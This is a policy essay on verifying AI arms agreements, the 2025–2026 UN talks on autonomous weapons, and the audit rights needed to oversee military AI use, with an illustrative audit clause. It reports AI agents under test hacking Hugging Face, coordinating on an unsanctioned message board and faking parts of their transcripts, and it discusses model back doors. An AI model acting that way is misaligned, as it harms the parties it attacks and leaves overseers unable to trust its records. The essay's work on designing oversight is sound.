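Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judging that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technical advances. The two estimates are compatible, since engineers can know how to build a device that doesn't exist yet. Neither estimate means that inspectors could use working equipment in a headquarters now.

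The 2026 proposals tend to use simpler equipment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on network taps and rechecked samples instead of the chips' own reports. Dean and Larsen would rely on accounts of processor time. Mathematical proofs of which model ran also take much less computation than they did at the time of the 2025 proposals.

A bigger obstacle is that military use can require very few chips. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of high-end chips. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty that would require states to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Two ordinary AI servers, which together hold 16, would not exceed that limit. If a targeting request takes ten seconds on one chip,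 those servers could answer 1,000 requests in just over ten minutes. A drone may need only one small chip. Even a strict agreement on training could therefore have little effect on the military use of finished models.

Whistleblowers are the one layer of oversight that doesn't depend on the amount of hardware, and they can report on a site that inspectors have never heard of. Their record in arms control is mixed, and a tip is of little use unless someone with the power to inspect follows it up. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the Novichok program in the early 1990s, and Russia put him on trial before dropping the case. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals until 2019, after one was used in an attack in England.

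### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. None of its five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, has an inspectorate. An expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible sixth instrument.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of December 18, 2025, provides for no outside verification. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and could share its practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". After an incident that might have broken the laws of war, the state would need "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting, but no other state or international body would have a right to the results.

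Under the December draft, states were also not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. An inspector at a factory could have tried to check compliance. On September 3, 2026, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, cut a paragraph on manufacturing from the final draft. He said some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already have. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had also shortened another paragraph to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

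On the last day, American and Russian diplomats also forced out a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan Jingjing (2026), of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds from the same investigation that this happened in a meeting closed to civil society observers, with the UN's cameras off. Each of the two countries brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

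The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. At a meeting the following week, Brazil regretted that the text no longer mentioned traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a system acted as it did. Mexico and Cuba made similar complaints. Brazil said that all the previous versions had included traceability, although the December draft does not. A duty of traceability would have created records for inspectors to read, though it would not have required states to admit any inspectors.

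France listed "verification measures" among the report's contents at that meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This may be an interpretation error, because In den Bosch's summary covered definitions, legal rules, human judgment, risk reduction and accountability but did not mention verification.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Peru's ambassador had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, and on October 29, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted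 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

At the UN arms conference on autonomous weapons, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which openly favors a treaty, describes how the text was weakened during the night of November 20. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is legally binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward".

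States in these talks have argued mainly about rules and have hardly discussed outside inspection, but their positions on the rules suggest how they would respond to it. Russia holds that existing law is enough and that each state should decide on the "specific forms and methods" of human control, which would leave an inspector with no common standard to apply. The United States prefers voluntary norms and exchanges of practice, which it describes as a way to build confidence. In 2025 a White House official told the UN that Washington would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI. India also favors exchanges of practice and points out that countries face different security threats.

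Austria wants binding rules because it fears that differing national interpretations will weaken the law. The ICRC also wants binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But its summary of what a treaty needs (ICRC, 2026) lists limits on the weapons and their targets and doesn't mention inspectors. Supporters may have decided to get rules agreed before asking for inspections.

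Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. Supporters could go outside the convention, where Russia and the United States have no veto, and write a treaty that includes inspections. But the inspectors would have no right to enter either country unless it joined.

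## What would audit rights have to include to be meaningful?

If no law or treaty gives outsiders a right of access, they have to accept whatever access the host offers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

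OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the investigation covered only seven agreed questions, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI was fairly cooperative, but an audit right would also have to work on a military command that had broken a rule and might be much less cooperative.

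### Queries, model internals, and documents and staff

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send requests to a model and read its answers. "White-box" access lets them examine the model itself, including its parameters and the intermediate values it computes, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data, details of how people use the system and the results of internal tests.

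Queries alone are not enough for an audit because a model can receive far more requests than anyone can try. An auditor could send a million queries without using the phrase that triggers a back door. Queries also don't show which behavior comes from the model and which comes from the filters around it.

An auditor who can only query the system installed on a classified network could ask it to track an American's phone and see whether it complied. This would test the safeguards on that day but would not reveal whether anyone had made the same request before. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Audit rights should include query access, since a command's documents may describe a filter that someone has switched off.

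White-box access would let the auditor confirm that the installed model is the approved one and look for signs of a back door. The Pentagon should want this too, because it fears that a developer might poison a model. But even a complete understanding of the model would not show whether an officer had opened the imagery before approving a strike.

How much an auditor gains from seeing a model's internals depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as simulated auditors and varied what each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. More queries and computing capacity helped more than seeing the internals when the auditor had to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In detecting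 lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first layer of internal values that the auditor could see. The first two tasks used small classifiers, so these results may not carry over to a military system, but they suggest that an auditor with only queries is in the weakest position when the host might cheat.

Audits of military use depend most on access to documents and staff. Casper and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with developers, value documents partly for helping auditors design better tests of the model. In an audit of a command, the logged requests, approvals and orders are the main evidence, and tests of the model help auditors interpret them.

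### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, auditors get more access and time, and rely less on the company's word. The table applies the levels to a command using AI on a classified network, a case the paper does not develop.

| Level | Access | What an auditor could establish | What the auditor could miss |
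|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of queries, some documents and interviews | Whether the installed system complies with forbidden requests in tests, and whether written rules exist | How officers use the system in practice |
| 2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, samples of logs and wider interviews | Whether the tested version is the one in use, and whether officers followed the rules in the sampled cases | Unsampled systems and deliberate concealment |
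| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Whether the logs include all major uses, and whether changes have undone earlier findings | Collusion or sabotaged monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Whether a determined military is hiding even fairly small uses | Entirely new methods of evasion |

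Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. A $1 million audit would be half a percent of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and said level 4 was not yet feasible.

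Level 2 is a sensible target for military use. In the Minab case, a level 1 auditor would probably have learned that the targeting software had warnings about old intelligence, and might have stopped there. A level 2 auditor, who could read logs and interview officers, might have found that commanders were bypassing the warnings, if CNN's sources are right. But level 2 assumes that the audited party is not actively deceiving the auditor, and armies are trained in deception, though they usually use it against the enemy.

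### What the auditor may examine

Audit rights should cover what people do with the system and let the auditor choose which dates to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm as a component of a larger system. A narrow date range can mislead in the same way. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI set July 7 to 13 as the period for the Hugging Face investigation, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

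The audit also has to cover requests that no filter flagged, since a classifier can mislabel surveillance work as ordinary coding. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recommends also checking for answers that combine the language of refusal with substantive operational content. An auditor who saw only a count of refusals might conclude that the safeguards had worked in those cases.

The Pentagon should have to keep complete records for at least three years, and longer if an audit is still open. Its own terms for award recipients, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, impose a similar rule. Without a fixed period, a unit could delete its logs on a routine schedule just before an audit without breaking any rule. Judge Lin's August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes a monitoring tool in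 the government version of Claude that already records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, but an auditor could start with them.

An AI system may falsify its own records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had faked parts of roughly 7 percent of them to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the fakes the researchers saw were small tests. A military log should therefore record each command on the machine that carries it out, where neither the unit nor the agent can edit the entry. The auditor also needs the signed contract, since even a government lawyer gave The Intercept (2026) contradictory answers about which version of an OpenAI agreement was final.

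The auditor should choose which cases to examine, because even a willing host can hand over an incomplete selection. According to METR (2026), OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, first to clarify how it had put the datasets together and later to give them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. An auditor who has a complete index from the start can combine a random sample with a search for suspicious cases.

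Logs may record that someone dismissed a warning but not why, so the auditor must be able to interview staff. Analysts should be able to speak without their commander in the room, for much the same reason that Red Cross delegates insist on seeing prisoners alone.

An audit finding can go out of date while the auditor is still writing it up, because even if the model stays the same, someone may relax a filter, connect a new database or rewrite the standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. The Pentagon should tell the auditor about every such change and keep each old version for as long as it keeps the logs. With a new 400-gigabyte model every month, three years of versions would take up 14.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, so storage is not much of an obstacle. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, goes further in the Lieber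 Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), proposing that supply contracts bind manufacturers to a new legal review of a weapon whenever an update changes it beyond a certain threshold.

The right also has to bind the integrators. Toh and Mullins point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. An audit clause in OpenAI's contract would not cover the logs in Palantir's software. Cities that buy AI for public spaces have a similar problem, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes contracts with review rights that extend to every supplier whose work is material to the system.

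### Who audits, and what happens to the findings

The command under audit shouldn't choose the auditor or control the auditor's pay. Wijk and colleagues took no money from OpenAI, but an auditor who works for months needs a salary. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and at level 3 they require someone other than the audited party to pay the auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Without these, a retired colonel might audit a former command while hoping for a job with its main contractor.

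The Pentagon could also make audit rights useless by delaying auditors' security clearances. Anthropic's vetting lasted 18 months, so the government would have to clear a pool of auditors in advance.

Findings should go to someone outside the audited command, and another executive agency may not be independent enough. Trump administration officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An auditor who reports to congressional committees and the defense secretary at the same time is harder to silence. The public can get a summary with a statement saying whether anything important to the audit's conclusions was removed. Wijk and colleagues put such a statement at the top of their report because OpenAI could redact it. On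 a military audit, it would tell readers how far to trust the summary without revealing the secret material.

Developers should also be told about faults in their models, even if they don't see the cases where they occurred. Lin's August ruling describes how Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem.

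Each step needs a deadline, because a command can outlast an audit by delaying without ever refusing access. GAO's recommendations on responsible AI had no deadlines, and the Pentagon was slow to act on them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when the audited party refuses access without adequate reason. For a strike, it would be fairer to report that the command had not shown it followed the rule than to report that it broke the rule. That finding would still be damaging enough to make a command search harder for missing records.

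Protection from retaliation has to cover soldiers who talk, the auditors, and any company that requests an audit. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. But the ruling came six months after the government acted, and a month later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. That would do little to reassure a supplier deciding whether to ask an awkward question. A statute could forbid the Pentagon from excluding a company for requesting an audit, and require it to prove that it had another reason for any exclusion.

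A breach found in an audit must also have a consequence. *The urban right to AI* proposes that each contract name the office that can pause a system, require corrections or end its use. In the military, the consequence should be as narrow as the breach allows. Suspending one function at one command could stop a fault without taking the tool away from other units that depend on it.

### Why contract remedies come too late

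Tillipman explains that a supplier with all these rights in its contract would have little recourse if the Pentagon ignored them. Under an ordinary federal contract, it would typically have to keep working while pursuing a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, which may take months or years and usually ends in a payment. Money is a poor remedy for this kind of breach. If a command uses a model to track Americans, the developer may not have lost any money, and the people tracked aren't parties to the contract.

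The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were "other transaction" agreements, which it uses for research, prototypes and some production. Training material from ACC (2025), an association of corporate lawyers, lists the Contract Disputes Act among the laws that do not apply to these agreements. The parties may copy the Act's dispute procedures into their agreement, but they do not have to. An audit right therefore exists only if someone negotiated it. If OpenAI's agreement includes one, it may be in the oversight section, which the government redacted. Outsiders may not even know that an agreement exists because, according to Poulson, these deals are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's spending database.

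Some outside scrutiny remains possible. The laws that ACC lists as still applying include the Freedom of Information Act, which The Intercept used to get its contract papers, and GAO's access to records. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman notes that a contractor can use the flexibility of an "other transaction" to embed restrictions, just as an agency can use it to secure broad rights. When an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, it starts from the vendor's standard terms and has trouble obtaining adequate audit rights even for itself.

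A supplier's last resort is to end the contract, which OpenAI says it could do if the government violated the terms. Tillipman objects that termination withdraws the technology entirely, and only after the misuse has happened. In wartime, a supplier may not be able to end the contract. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

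At a meeting on February 24, according to Lin's ruling, Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes draft purchasing rules that would make vendors grant the government irrevocable rights of lawful use. This appears to refer to the GSA's March clause, but the GSA dropped that license in June. Under a future rule of this kind, suppliers could not even threaten to withdraw.

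### Contract, regulation or statute

A contract is the quickest way to establish an audit right. OpenAI and the Pentagon, for example, rewrote their surveillance terms in three days. A contract can also specify exactly which log to keep and on which server. But it binds only the parties that signed it, so the audit right does not carry over if the Pentagon moves its work to another supplier.

A regulation could cover many suppliers at once, but the main purchasing regulation does not apply to "other transactions", so a clause added to it would miss some of the most important AI deals. The Pentagon could write its own directive, but the next secretary could withdraw it, and Hegseth's January memo set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the memo, points out that this waiver power comes as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are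 shrinking the workforce that would need to use it wisely.

The board cannot enact a statute. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that only legislation creates constraints that survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could also protect soldiers who talk to an auditor and require the secretary to respond to findings. A supplier cannot reliably secure either by bargaining. But getting Congress to act is difficult. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most capable AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan (2026) quotes its co-sponsor Lori Trahan as saying that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". That is a good principle for AI in general, but an auditor of classified targeting has to work at least partly inside that apparatus.

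Allenhöfer sees procurement as an interim measure until binding rules exist, and as a permanent way to set operational details that general regulation can't reach. The same division would suit audit rights. A statute should create the right, the auditor and the duty to respond, while contracts should specify which records companies keep. Otherwise, an auditor could have a statutory right to a log that no company had agreed to keep.

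### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, not existing or proposed law. It assumes Congress has passed a statute requiring the clause in every agreement for AI the Pentagon uses in targeting or surveillance.

*Illustrative clause: audit of military AI use*

1. The Auditor may examine any use of the AI system to choose targets or to analyze information about people in the United States, and may choose the dates.
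2. The Department and its contractors shall keep full records of each use, and every version of the system, for three years or until any open audit ends, whichever is later.
3. The Department shall provide a complete index of uses within 5 days of a request, and the full record of any use the Auditor selects within 15 days of the selection. If an operation is still under way, its commander may delay a record by up to 30 days, with written reasons.
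4. The Auditor may test the system, and may interview anyone who used, supplied or maintained it without their superiors present.
5. The Department shall notify the Auditor within 3 days of any change to the model, its instructions or its filters. The change need not wait for the Auditor.
6. Every contractor and subcontractor that handles requests or answers shall accept the same duties.
7. The head of GAO shall select the Auditor by lot from a list of qualified people who already hold clearances, and shall pay the Auditor from money that Congress sets aside.
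8. Within 60 days of the request, the Auditor shall report to the Secretary, the inspector general and the armed services and intelligence committees, and shall publish a summary stating whether redactions removed anything important.
9. Nobody may penalize a person or company for requesting, conducting or assisting an audit.
10. Within 10 days of a report of a breach, the Secretary shall correct it, suspend the affected function, or explain to the committees in writing why neither is possible. If the Department withholds a record without adequate reason, the Auditor shall report that it has not shown compliance.

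The auditor cannot order a suspension, partly for constitutional reasons. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove, in that case the head of GAO.

Suppose a command uses a model to propose buildings to strike, and its rules require an analyst to re-check any intelligence more than a year old. On April 1 a sergeant tells the auditor that analysts are dismissing the warnings about old intelligence in batches. The next day the auditor requests the index for March, and receives it on April 7. It lists 388 requests, each about one building, but the cloud host's records show 400. The integrator traces the 12 missing requests to a crashed server and restores them.

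The auditor draws 60 of the 400 requests at random. The commander withholds two of them until May because the operation is still under way. In nine of the 60 cases, an officer approved the building on old intelligence that nobody had re-checked. That 15 percent rate in the sample suggests a true rate between about 7 and 27 percent, or very roughly 30 to 105 of the 400 buildings. In a private interview, an analyst explains that a colonel had ordered the team to dismiss the warnings so that it could meet a daily quota. The auditor reruns the nine requests on the saved version of the model without the old reports, and six of the buildings no longer appear on the list.

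The auditor reports on May 29. On June 5 the secretary suspends the function at that command until analysts have re-checked every building still on its target list. The developer learns that its model gives old reports too much weight, but not where any of the buildings are. The public learns that one command broke its re-checking rule in 15 percent of the sampled cases.

Two months is faster than a contract claim, but too late for anyone in a building the command wrongly struck in March. The last step is also weak, because the secretary could write to the committees that the war leaves no time for re-checking. The committees could then hold hearings, try to cut off money for the function or do nothing.

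### Objections to the right itself

Each auditor who reads a target list might leak it. To address a similar worry about companies' secrets, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work on site, or run tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, with legal penalties for leaks. They suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival developers try to hire them. Some companies have accepted the risk of sharing secrets with outsiders. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a report published in May 2026.

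Leaked military secrets can get people killed, so a military auditor should read the logs inside the classified network and take only the findings out. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, and another dozen careful readers would add little risk. Secrecy is still a good reason not to show the same logs to developers or foreign inspectors. If a report would identify a human source, the commander should be able to redact the name, even though this makes the audit less thorough.

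The worry about delay in combat applies mostly to approval in advance, which the illustrative clause doesn't require. Interviews would still take analysts away from their work, and a suspension could deprive a unit under fire of a useful tool, so the secretary needs a way to refuse. Officers who expect an audit may also hesitate before a strike, which could do harm or could be what the situation calls for.

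The objection about private power is strongest against a developer's own audit right. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon, and Toh and Mullins quote Emil Michael's complaint about putting military rules "in the hands of one private company". Rozenshtein, who distrusts this administration, partly agrees. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. An elected government has good reason to reject audits against company rules it never accepted. The objection doesn't apply to an auditor that Congress creates to check compliance with the law. Such an auditor would give elected officials more control, since, as Toh and Mullins argue, the military has limited capacity to oversee the AI it rents. Under this arrangement, however, nobody could audit a red line like Anthropic's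 unless the Pentagon agreed to it or Congress enacted it.

America's adversaries are unlikely to accept comparable audits, which is a strong reason not to admit their inspectors without getting the same access in return. But a domestic audit checks whether American officers follow American rules, which they have to do whatever the enemy does. An army also gains nothing by hitting the wrong building. Publishing the findings is a real problem, though, because revealing that a command relies on old imagery would let the enemy know that moving its depots might protect them. Publication may therefore have to wait until the command has fixed the fault.

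Brundage and colleagues support audits but worry that they could turn into box-ticking, because people who know what is being measured will try to score well on it. If auditors check how long the imagery stayed on the screen, some officers will open it and look at something else. No clause can prevent this, but auditors can change what they measure from one visit to the next and ask officers what the imagery showed.
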